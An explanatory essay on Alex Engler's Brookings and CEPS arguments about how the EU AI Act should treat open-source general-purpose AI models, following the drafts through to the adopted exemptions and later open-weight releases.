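# Alex Engler's Brookings writing on the EU AI Act and open-source AI

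## Alex Engler and the draft EU rules on general-purpose AI

Alex Engler is a data scientist and policy researcher who wrote about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, while the EU institutions were negotiating it. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put the Act forward in April 2021. The Council of the EU (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament (the elected chamber) then had to agree on one text, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In his best-known piece, *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (Brookings, 2022), Engler argued that the Council was wrong to place duties on developers who give their models away.

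The dispute concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, also known as foundation models. These models are trained on large amounts of data, can do many tasks, and can be adapted to more. Some companies offer only API access, which lets customers send inputs over the internet and receive outputs without getting a copy of the model. With an open-source release, anyone may download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and use and change them under a free licence. People often call a model "open-weight" if its developer releases only the parameters.

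### Engler's career and writings

Engler worked for ten years as a data scientist in policy research and government, including at the Urban Institute and in Congress. He ran a master's programme in computational analysis and public policy at the University of Chicago before joining the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. There he studied how AI affects government and society, and his reports included work on auditing hiring algorithms. He was also an associate fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and taught at Georgetown University. According to *Alex C. Engler*, a biography on the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's website, he worked on the AI Act in Berlin and Brussels as a Fulbright-Schuman scholar.

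He left Brookings in 2023. The University of Pennsylvania's *Welcoming Our New Staff* (2025) lists two later White House posts: Assistant Director of AI Policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then Director for Democracy and Technology at the National Security Council. The OSTP (2023) staff list for 2 October of that year does not include him, so he probably started there after that date. He is now executive director of a research centre at the university.

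His main writings on the Act date from June 2022 to June 2023:

- June 2022: *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*, a Brookings report. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world, because companies apply them everywhere or because other states copy them.
- August 2022: the Brookings essay on open-source models.
- September 2022: two CEPS papers. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, sorted the ways in which organisations build and supply AI into seven types and asked whom the Act would bind in each. A companion paper, written with two further co-authors, dealt with the Act's place among other EU digital laws.
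- April 2023: *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a Brookings comparison of the two systems.
- June 2023: *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, a Brookings essay. A trilogue is the closing negotiation in which Commission, Council and Parliament settle a common text.

Google donates to Brookings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund the paper Engler wrote with Andrea Renda, a CEPS researcher. Brookings and CEPS both attribute the views to the authors alone.

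### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission proposed banning the unacceptable uses and requiring disclosure for a few others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Most of the remaining duties concerned high-risk systems. A system could be high-risk because it was part of a product covered by existing EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its intended purpose was on a list of sensitive uses, including biometric identification, access to education, and employment.

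Most duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, whether "for payment or free of charge". The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep records, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then had to register the system in an EU database and complete a conformity assessment, which checked the system against all these requirements. Providers of hiring systems would run this check themselves. Remote biometric identification could require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess high-risk systems. National market surveillance authorities would check compliance afterwards and could penalise breaches.

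Organisations that used the system in their work, called "users" in early drafts and "deployers" in later ones, had far fewer obligations. They had to follow the instructions, keep relevant records and watch for serious malfunctions.

The Commission's proposal did not mention GPAI, but its definition of intended purpose left GPAI developers with almost no duties. It defined intended purpose as the use that the provider names in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The developer of a general language model names no specific use, so the model could not be high-risk, and its developer, though a provider, owed none of the high-risk duties. If another company then trained the model further for a sensitive use, that company became the provider of a high-risk system. A developer who sold API access avoided the high-risk duties for the same reason. Engler and Renda concluded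 that GPAI developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" fall outside the Act's oversight.

This left the company at the end of the chain responsible for things it might not be able to know. A customer with API access cannot examine the model. A company that downloads the model can test and retrain it, but it does not normally get the original training data, and the high-risk rules also cover data. The Commission wrote in a recital that suppliers of pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that built on their work. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before a law's binding articles, and the articles did not require this cooperation.

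### The Slovenian draft of November 2021

Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the presidency drafts the compromise texts that the governments discuss. Slovenia circulated the first of these on 29 November 2021, after 18 member states had sent written comments. This draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems. Placing such a system on the market, or using it, would not "by themselves only" bring it under the Act. Anyone who marketed or used it for a purpose that the Act covered would count as the provider, as would anyone who built it into a covered system, with or without changes. Slovenia also amended the definition of intended purpose to state that general-purpose systems do not have one.

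All of this applied whether or not the system was open-source, so at this stage open-source developers, like companies that sold their models, had no duties for the release itself.

Readers disagreed about how much the Slovenian draft changed. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes it as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act's scope, and Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) has the same reading in its title, though with an exception for high-risk applications. Engler and Renda thought that Slovenia had only made explicit what already followed from the Commission's text. Their reading is the better one on the question of duties. Under both texts, a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model was high-risk and the same company was responsible for it, and the model's developer already had almost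 no duties under the Commission's text. The practical gain for developers was certainty, since they no longer had to infer their position from a definition.

### The French draft of May 2022

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach on 13 May. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaces Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. The French presidency said it wanted to divide responsibility fairly along the value chain, the sequence of organisations that develop an AI system and put it to use. Engler and Renda found the same concern in the Parliament and among member states, where many assumed that the original developers would often be technology giants with more money and knowledge than the companies that built on their models.

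The new duties applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. For these systems, France wanted every reference to the intended purpose read as a reference to possible use. This change removed the reason GPAI developers had been free of duties. Someone can use a language model for hiring, for example, even though hiring is not its intended purpose. Because the high-risk list contains so many uses, Engler and Renda expected the duties to reach practically every GPAI system.

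A developer covered by the rule had to meet the requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It had to assess its own conformity, monitor the system after release and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. It also had to give companies that built high-risk systems on its model the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. France left out some of the usual high-risk requirements, including human oversight and record-keeping, which would make little sense for a model not tied to a particular setting. The duties applied even if a customer was going to train the model further.

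The French draft explicitly included open-source developers by defining a general-purpose system regardless of how it reached the market, "including as open source software". The Slovenian draft had also treated them like everyone else, but under the French draft this meant they had the same duties.

There were three ways out:

- Research. An exemption that Slovenia had introduced covered systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also left research activity alone as long as this did not lead to a system on the market.
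- Excluded uses. A developer owed nothing under the new rules if it explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion failed if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If it learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it had to take all necessary measures to prevent more.
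- Size. The duties did not apply to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, which Engler and Renda give as those with fewer than 250 employees and an annual turnover of less than €50 million.

The size limits apply to the company, regardless of how capable its model is. A company of 100 people could release a very capable system without having to meet any of the requirements, while a large manufacturer that published a modest one would have to meet them all.

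Both drafts were working papers from a presidency to the other governments. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), so the French text was still open to change when Engler published his essay in August.

### One hiring tool under three texts

Suppose a group trains a language model and publishes it for anyone to download. A software firm trains the model further on CVs and past hiring decisions and sells the result under its own name as a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer buys the tool. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use in all three texts, but they assign the duties differently.

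| | Commission, April 2021 | Slovenian draft, November 2021 | French draft, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that publishes the model | No high-risk duties | No duties for the release, now in express terms | Its own set of duties, unless an exemption applies |
| Software firm that sells the ranking tool | All duties of a high-risk provider | The same | The same, with a claim to information from the group |
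| Employer that uses the tool | Limited user duties | The same | The same |

The software firm's position hardly changes. It chose the tool's purpose, so it is responsible for the tool under every version. If the employer had downloaded the model and built the tool itself, it would have been both the provider and the user.

How the French draft affects the group depends on the exemptions. The research exemption fits poorly because the group has invited the public to use its model for any purpose. Engler and Renda thought that this exemption could not cover open-source models, since the Council treated them as placed on the market. That is open to some doubt, because the Council's definition of making a system available on the market requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free. A company that publishes a model to attract customers would probably meet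 that condition, but volunteers might argue that they do not, and the French draft does not settle the question.

The group could instead write in its instructions that nobody may use the model for hiring or any other high-risk purpose. That would protect it at first, and one software firm ignoring the instructions would hardly amount to a statistically significant trend. But if dozens of firms did the same and the group heard of it, it would have to act. A company that offers its model through an API can close a customer's account, but the group cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so Engler and Renda expected API providers to find this exemption easier to use than open-source developers would.

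Many groups would be exempt because of their size. A start-up with 40 employees and little revenue would have no obligations under the new articles, whatever its instructions say. But the exemption covers all of Article 4b, including the duty to pass information down the chain. The software firm would then have all the obligations it had under the Commission's proposal. When asking the start-up how it trained the model, the firm could rely only on a recital about cooperation.

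## The August 2022 argument against regulating open-source models

Three months after the French draft, Engler published a Brookings essay opposing the draft's duties on developers of open-source general-purpose models. He accepted that the Council had reasons to regulate general-purpose models, since their abilities were growing quickly, they could produce disinformation and deepfakes, and customers with API access could not examine them. But he expected the draft to discourage open releases, which would give large technology companies more control over AI and leave the public knowing less about it.

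### The essay's argument

Engler first argued that the Act already dealt with harmful uses. If a company used a downloaded model to screen job applicants or built it into a dangerous product, that company would have to meet the Act's requirements, so he saw little need for further duties when a model was released. The same reasoning applies to models behind an API, and Engler criticised the Council for regulating general-purpose models themselves, whether or not they were open-source. The rest of his arguments were specific to open source.

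Engler argued that imposing legal duties on developers when they release open-source models would expose them to liability. Developers could not be sure how regulators in different member states would interpret the requirements, and a company whose product had caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the developers of the open-source model inside it. He thought these risks would give developers a strong reason not to publish models, or possibly any software that contained one.

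Engler discussed two of the draft's exemptions. He thought the research exemption would do little for open-source developers, because they mostly want to build things that people use. The other exemption was for developers who rule out high-risk uses. He described it as requiring them to ban misuse and succeed in preventing it, which is impossible once other people have copies of the model. That overstates the condition a little, since the Council of the EU's text did not say that developers would lose the exemption if their measures against misuse failed. But he did not mention that the text also denied the exemption to developers with sufficient reason to expect misuse. This condition supports his argument better, because anyone who offers a capable model to the whole world has such a reason.

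Engler thought fewer open releases would matter because there were already so few. Training a leading model might cost many millions of dollars, and he expected companies to publish less as their models became more commercial. Google had released the language model BERT and OpenAI had released GPT-2, but he did not think the public could count on more such releases. Non-profit alternatives were scarce. The Allen Institute for AI, which had released the model ELMo, was considering a move away from language models. EleutherAI, a group of researchers who had worked together since mid-2020, had built open versions of large language models. Engler found BLOOM the most promising. More than 900 researchers had just completed this model, which covers 46 human languages, in a project organised by the company Hugging Face.

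He also wrote that researchers had used open models to show how a model attaches bias to particular words, compare how reliably different models write code, and measure the carbon emissions from AI development. Engler thought this knowledge helped outsiders criticise corporate systems, and gave the example of video makers who together tested YouTube and showed that it was unfairly withholding advertising money from LGBTQ content. The example is weak support, since they tested the platform from outside and Engler does not say they used an open model. He is more persuasive when he argues that researchers inside companies are not entirely free to criticise their employer's products. He recalled that Timnit Gebru's employment at Google had ended in a conflict over criticism of its language models.

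Engler proposed returning to the Council's earlier approach, which he described as exempting open-source AI until someone used it for a high-risk application. The Slovenian draft had exempted all general-purpose systems in this way, so a full return to it would also have exempted the paid models of Google and OpenAI. That makes Google's donations to Brookings, which the essay discloses, more relevant, though Engler's criticism of large technology companies does not suggest that the donations influenced him.

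Brookings made an "editorial revision" to the essay on 1 September 2022 without explaining what it had changed. The closing paragraph of the revised version is identical to the one that Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022) quoted on 24 August, so the conclusion did not change.

### Engler's 2021 report on open-source software

The essay draws on Engler's 2021 Brookings report, *How open-source software shapes AI policy*. The report covered the free software that data scientists use to build AI systems, not trained models. Engler found that such software speeds up the adoption of AI, helps developers detect bias, and helps scientists check one another's work. In the 2022 essay, he repeated these findings and wrote that they largely held for general-purpose models too.

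Engler did not repeat his earlier findings about competition. The main free toolkits for deep learning, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook, whose employees still did most of the work on them. Engler had written that publishing these tools might entrench both companies further. The companies benefited from academics' public research with the tools and could recruit from a generation of engineers who had trained on them. He wrote that calling this "democratizing" technology was "euphemistic". He had also called easy-to-use AI software a "double-edged sword", because it helped people carry out cyberattacks and make deepfakes.

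The two pieces are compatible if the effect of an open release depends on who controls it. BLOOM does not strengthen Google in the way that TensorFlow does. But the essay claims that open models in general challenge the dominance of large companies, and two of its examples, BERT and GPT-2, came from such companies or their close partners. The 2021 report also gives reason to doubt the prediction that companies would lose interest in open releases, because it explains why a company might give AI software away in order to compete, and the same motives could apply to models.

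### Press coverage and the exchange with Emily Bender

The technology site TechCrunch covered the essay in early September. According to ETCentric's *EU’s AI Act Could Present Dangers for Open-Source Coders* (2022), TechCrunch repeated the scenario of a company suing open-source developers and added the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its licence prohibited certain kinds of content, yet people were soon using it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that the draft could have a chilling effect on open text generators, which he thought could help others catch up with Google and Meta. His institute had released one of Engler's examples, so he had an interest in the outcome.

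On a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Andrii Berezovskyi objected that Engler was not a lawyer and that the proposal contained nothing about open source. But Berezovskyi had searched the Commission's 2021 text, while Engler was writing about the Council's text, which explicitly includes open-source software.

A longer debate began when Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, wrote a Twitter thread about an article that had quoted the essay. VentureBeat, another technology site, reported the exchange and interviewed Engler. Bender said that she had not studied the Act, but that innovation needs regulation to steer it away from exploitative and harmful practices. Engler replied that he favoured regulating AI, and that the rules should apply whenever somebody uses a model for something dangerous. He wanted the law to exempt only the open-sourcing of models,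 not the models themselves.

Bender answered that if the law is meant to secure documentation, only the people who collect the training data can document it thoroughly. She considered forbidding commercial products based on poorly documented models and leaving the liability with the companies selling them, which is close to Engler's position. VentureBeat reports no direct reply from Engler on this point. His nearest answer was that most open-source developers don't plan to sell anything and already struggle to compete with big firms, and that legal requirements would be one more barrier for them, while companies with APIs would carry on as before. That is a reason to keep a documentation duty light, but it does not show that anyone else could document the data. Bender was right about this, because a firm that builds a high-risk system needs to know about the training data to meet its own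 obligations.

Her other objection concerned private individuals. Someone could download Stable Diffusion, or GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, and flood websites with toxic content. Rules for commercial products do not help here, because no company is selling a product. Engler told VentureBeat that EU requirements would have little effect, since a developer could release the model somewhere else. He added that malicious people could still use a well-built model that met every requirement, as they can a lot of other software. Spammers, for example, have long been able to use public browser automation tools to create fake accounts.

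Engler makes a good point about malicious users, because accurate, well-documented models can still produce abuse. His point about releasing a model elsewhere weakens his own case, because rules that developers could avoid so easily would have deterred few of them outside Europe. It is also doubtful that developers could avoid the rules this way, since a model that people in the EU can download is arguably on the EU market wherever its developer is.

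### Small developers and the risk of lawsuits

The essay does not mention the French draft's exemption for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, which Engler and Renda described a month later. The exemption would not have applied to Google. OpenAI was much smaller in 2022 but probably near or over the limit of 250 employees.

EleutherAI was in a better position. EU law treats any body engaged in economic activity as an enterprise, whatever its legal form, so if EleutherAI's releases were an economic activity, the group was probably small enough to be exempt. If they were not, it could argue that a non-commercial release does not place anything on the market.

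BLOOM is a harder case because it is unclear who its provider was. If it was Hugging Face, a start-up that was probably within the limits, the model would have been exempt. If it was the whole collaboration, its size is open to argument, and the EU definition generally excludes enterprises in which public bodies hold at least a quarter of the control. The Act's definition of a provider did not depend on where a model was trained, although Engler thought BLOOM was more exposed because its developers had trained it on a French government supercomputer.

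The exemption would therefore have protected many of the developers Engler was most worried about. A successful project could still grow too large to qualify, and volunteers might not want to depend on a legal argument about what counts as an enterprise.

Engler did not name a legal basis for the lawsuit he imagined. The draft Act left enforcement to public authorities and gave companies no right to damages, so a deployer would have needed a claim under national law. A contract claim would have been difficult because common open-source licences disclaim all liability. A negligence claim was more plausible, since a court might have treated the Act's requirements as the standard for a careful developer. But the developers could have replied that the deployer chose how to use the system and had its own duty to check it. EU product liability law would have been of little use because it compensates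 injured people rather than businesses. The Commission's September 2022 proposal to reform that law also excluded open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

So a deployer could have sued volunteers but would probably have lost. Engler's argument could hold even then, because unpaid developers may be unwilling to risk even a weak claim. But it depends on the Act making a claim more likely, and the Act would hardly have done that for developers who were exempt from its requirements.

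### Open-weight releases since 2022

Some of the companies Engler had in mind did become less open. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading systems closed and that Meta publishes some models but not its most advanced ones. But other companies began to publish their models, and Chinese firms now lead. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists releases from the first months of 2026 by MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group in China, Arcee AI in the United States, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India. The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models in 2025 and far more of open ones, although users concentrated on a few of them.

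These companies have commercial reasons for giving models away. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days later because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's capacity would allow. This resembles the strategy at Google and Facebook that Engler described in 2021.

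Open models have also come closer to closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, a combined score of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index of benchmarks and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public.

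| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions.

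Engler feared that people would come to depend on models hidden behind APIs, but so far they have good alternatives. His warning about the French draft remains untested, because the draft never became law and nobody knows which companies would have withheld their models under it. He hoped for alternatives from non-profit projects like BLOOM, but companies now build the leading open models and can stop publishing them whenever it no longer suits their business. Europe's main developer, Mistral, also publishes models, but the Centre for Future Generations puts them 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems.

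### Misuse and the problem of recall

Engler's claim that the Act already covered harmful uses was true of the uses on its lists, but not of a private person making abusive images at home. He told VentureBeat that the Act did not really address people who use public models for nefarious purposes. Celebrity deepfakes were in the news in September 2022, but EU legislators did not agree until 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of that agreement, the providers covered by the ban include those whose systems are intended to produce such material. To that extent, the legislators used Engler's method of regulating the harmful application.

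Cyberattacks are a more recent problem. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use programs that direct an AI model to find and exploit weaknesses automatically. The agency said this is cheap because attackers combine the programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

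The NCSC's warning bears out Bender's concern about what people might do with downloaded models. But attackers also get access to closed models through resellers, and the agency gave no figures for either kind of model. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Prevention may become harder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

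The main argument for acting before release is that nobody can recall a model afterwards. A company with an API can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but the Centre for Future Generations points out that downloaded copies spread through other websites and file-sharing networks. Users can remove a model's safeguards with little skill or money, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without them. Licences offer weak protection. Users allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. The centre wants developers to provide stronger evidence of safety before they release more capable models.

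Engler drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that developers cannot control copies of their models. He thought the law should not hold them responsible for what other people do with those copies. Which view is right depends largely on whether a check before release can reduce the harm, and Engler said in 2022 that nobody had clearly shown this. Moonshot has since tried such a check. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. Users may be able to restore the ability with further training, but only the developer could reduce it in every copy from the start.

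The French draft did not clearly require a test of this kind. Its requirements came from the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Engler saw this mismatch and told VentureBeat that it "would be one thing" if the Act had declared the spread of large models dangerous and tried to slow it, but the Act did not.

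## From the 2022 proposals to the open-source exemption in the law

Five weeks after the Brookings essay, in which he had mainly told the Council what not to do, Engler returned to open-source models in a CEPS paper written with Andrea Renda. They looked for a general principle for dividing duties among the companies that build an AI system, and proposed rules for closed models as well as open ones.

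### The CEPS paper of September 2022

Engler and Renda thought the law should ideally place responsibility on whoever can most effectively recognise a risk and act to reduce it. They took this principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1970 about the "cheapest cost avoider". To apply it to AI, legislators have to ask who in the value chain can most easily detect a risk and who can best reduce it, and these may be different companies. For example, the developer of a language model knows how it works but not where customers will use it, while a firm that turns it into a hiring tool knows the setting and can monitor the results but may understand little about the model. In that situation, they argued, the developer has to share information with the firm.

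Three of their six recommendations dealt with GPAI:

- API access. They did not want to ban high-risk systems built on API access, but they wanted the Act to discourage them, because a customer who cannot examine a model will rarely be able to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act could require developers to work with such customers before and after release, or encourage them to hand over the model itself with detailed documentation.
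- Soft commitments. No developer can assess every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Engler and Renda suggested that developers state which uses they had designed the model for and which they considered unsafe, and that they could sign a voluntary code of conduct.
- Open-source release. The Act should exempt anyone who puts a complete model online under an open-source licence. Whoever then used it in a high-risk system would be responsible for that system alone.

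The third recommendation only partly fits Engler and Renda's principle. A firm that downloads a model is well placed to find many of its risks, but it depends on the developer to document the training data. Engler and Renda called such documentation "very valuable" to later developers, and writing it costs little compared with training the model. Their principle therefore seems to support a light documentation duty even for open-source developers. They preferred a full exemption because researchers who were unsure whether the rules covered them might not publish.

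The Future of Life Institute helped fund the paper but had argued the opposite four months earlier. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gave reasons for regulating general-purpose systems and suggested wording for the new articles.

### Engler's proposal of November 2022

Engler went further on closed models in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), an article for Tech Policy Press. In September he had wanted to encourage developers to hand over their models, but now he wanted to require it for every high-risk use, including hiring, medicine, education and financial services. Companies selling models for these uses would have to give customers the model itself, along with documentation of the data and training. Customers could then test the model without limit and would bear full responsibility for the finished system. Because the rule would cover any pre-trained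 model, legislators would not need to define GPAI.

The proposal would have been costly for companies that sell API access, including Google, a Brookings donor. It would also have been hard on some customers. As Engler and Renda had mentioned, a small firm may lack the hardware to run a very large model. Developers who refused to hand over their best models would have left the high-risk market.

In the same article, Engler distinguished the risks of commercial use from what he called "proliferation harms", such as harassment, disinformation and pornographic deepfakes made with freely available models. He conceded that his proposal would not prevent these harms and would probably make them "mildly worse". He saw no rule for models that would stop them, and looked instead to content moderation and laws on online platforms. His view of closed models hardened between August and November, but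 he did not change his position on open-source release.

### The clause in the Parliament and the Council

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee was the first EU body to propose an explicit exemption for open source. Its role was advisory, since the internal market and civil liberties committees led the Parliament's work on the Act. The *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss, proposed exempting open-source AI systems from the Act until someone put them into service or charged for them, including for technical support. Whoever put such a system into service would take on the provider's duties.

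Engler and Renda welcomed this clause, including its limit on commercial activity. That limit was stricter than the one Engler proposed in August, which covered only use for high-risk applications. A volunteer project that sold support contracts for its model could have lost the committee's exemption even if no customer used the model for a high-risk application.

The Council did not follow, and its position of 6 December 2022 kept the words "including as open source software" in the definition of a general-purpose system, as EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* points out. It did soften the French draft by delaying the duties, for open and closed models alike, until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in separate legislation.

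OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament had not yet settled its position, and it now wrote specific rules for foundation models. The lead committees voted on 11 May 2023. Free-software campaigners were pleased at first. FSFE's *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023) reported that non-profits and projects up to the size of a micro-enterprise would be largely exempt. But the exemption covered open-source "AI components" and excluded foundation models, so open-source general-purpose models would have the same obligations as all others, as Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* noted. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted this position, which protected a great deal of open-source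 software but not the models Engler had written about.

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, the dataset developer LAION, and Open Future responded with a joint paper in 2023. They accepted that some of the duties the Parliament proposed were justified, but explained why volunteers could not meet others. A quality management system needs a defined final product and staff who know the law. Projects that borrow computing time cannot measure their energy use, because only the owner of the computers can. EleutherAI had operated for almost three years without being a legal entity, and it was unclear who would keep documents for ten years on behalf of such a group. The six organisations proposed basic duties for all foundation models on the market, with heavier ones only for models in commercial use or above some threshold.

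### The exemption in the adopted Act

The Council and the Parliament reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act adopted in 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has two open-source exemptions. Article 2(12) covers open-source AI systems, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, for a prohibited practice, or for a use that requires disclosure, such as a chatbot. Article 53(2) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. To qualify for this second exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute it, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use.

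| Duty of the model's developer | Closed GPAI model | Open-source GPAI model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
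| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The legislators justified the exemption in the recitals by saying that publishing a model's parameters, architecture and instructions already gives a high degree of transparency, so a further duty to document it adds less. The duties on training data and copyright remain because publication does not reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright. The required public summary of training data partly answers Emily Bender's objection about documentation, but it is a general account, much less detailed than the data documentation that a high-risk provider needs.

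Systemic-risk models are the most capable GPAI models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. These models get no exemption because their extra duties concern danger as well as transparency, and a fully open model can still be dangerous. The recitals add that measures may be harder to put in place after an open-source release, which is the recall problem again.

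The threshold does not follow capability closely. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 came out six months later and was stronger at reasoning. Its base model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

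In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who has these duties. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Uploading such a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, although the six organisations had asked for the opposite. A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large companies to ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. It may include proportionate restrictions for safety reasons. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model, for instance by requiring users to buy support to get access.

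These rules are light for the projects that Engler most wanted to protect. By the same estimate, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations, so a project like it would have to publish a training summary and adopt a copyright policy. BLOOM's developers voluntarily went further by releasing a search engine for the training data, as EleutherAI and its co-signatories describe. However, BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, so it may not count as open-source under the guidelines.

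The GPAI duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 law amending the Act did not change Article 53(2), and the main changes legislators agreed on concerned other matters.

### The hiring tool under the adopted Act

In the earlier example, a group publishes a language model, a software firm trains it further to rank job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. If the model is general-purpose and its licence qualifies, the group has to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy, but it does not have to write instructions against high-risk uses or watch for misuse. If the model is above the systemic-risk threshold, even a small group has every duty in the table.

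The French draft would have left a start-up of 40 employees with no duties. The adopted Act has no such exemption for GPAI developers, although the recitals allow simpler compliance for small companies and exclude people who develop models for non-professional or scientific purposes. Some small open-source developers therefore have more to do under the Act than under the draft that Engler opposed. Large companies that publish their models have much less to do, as long as the models stay below the threshold.

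The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, as it was in every earlier text. It does not also become the provider of a new GPAI model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that normally happens only if the further training uses more than a third of the original compute, and training on CVs would use a tiny fraction of it. The employer has more duties than in 2021, because it must now assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using one. Engler and Renda had supported both ideas, which came from the Parliament's lead committees.

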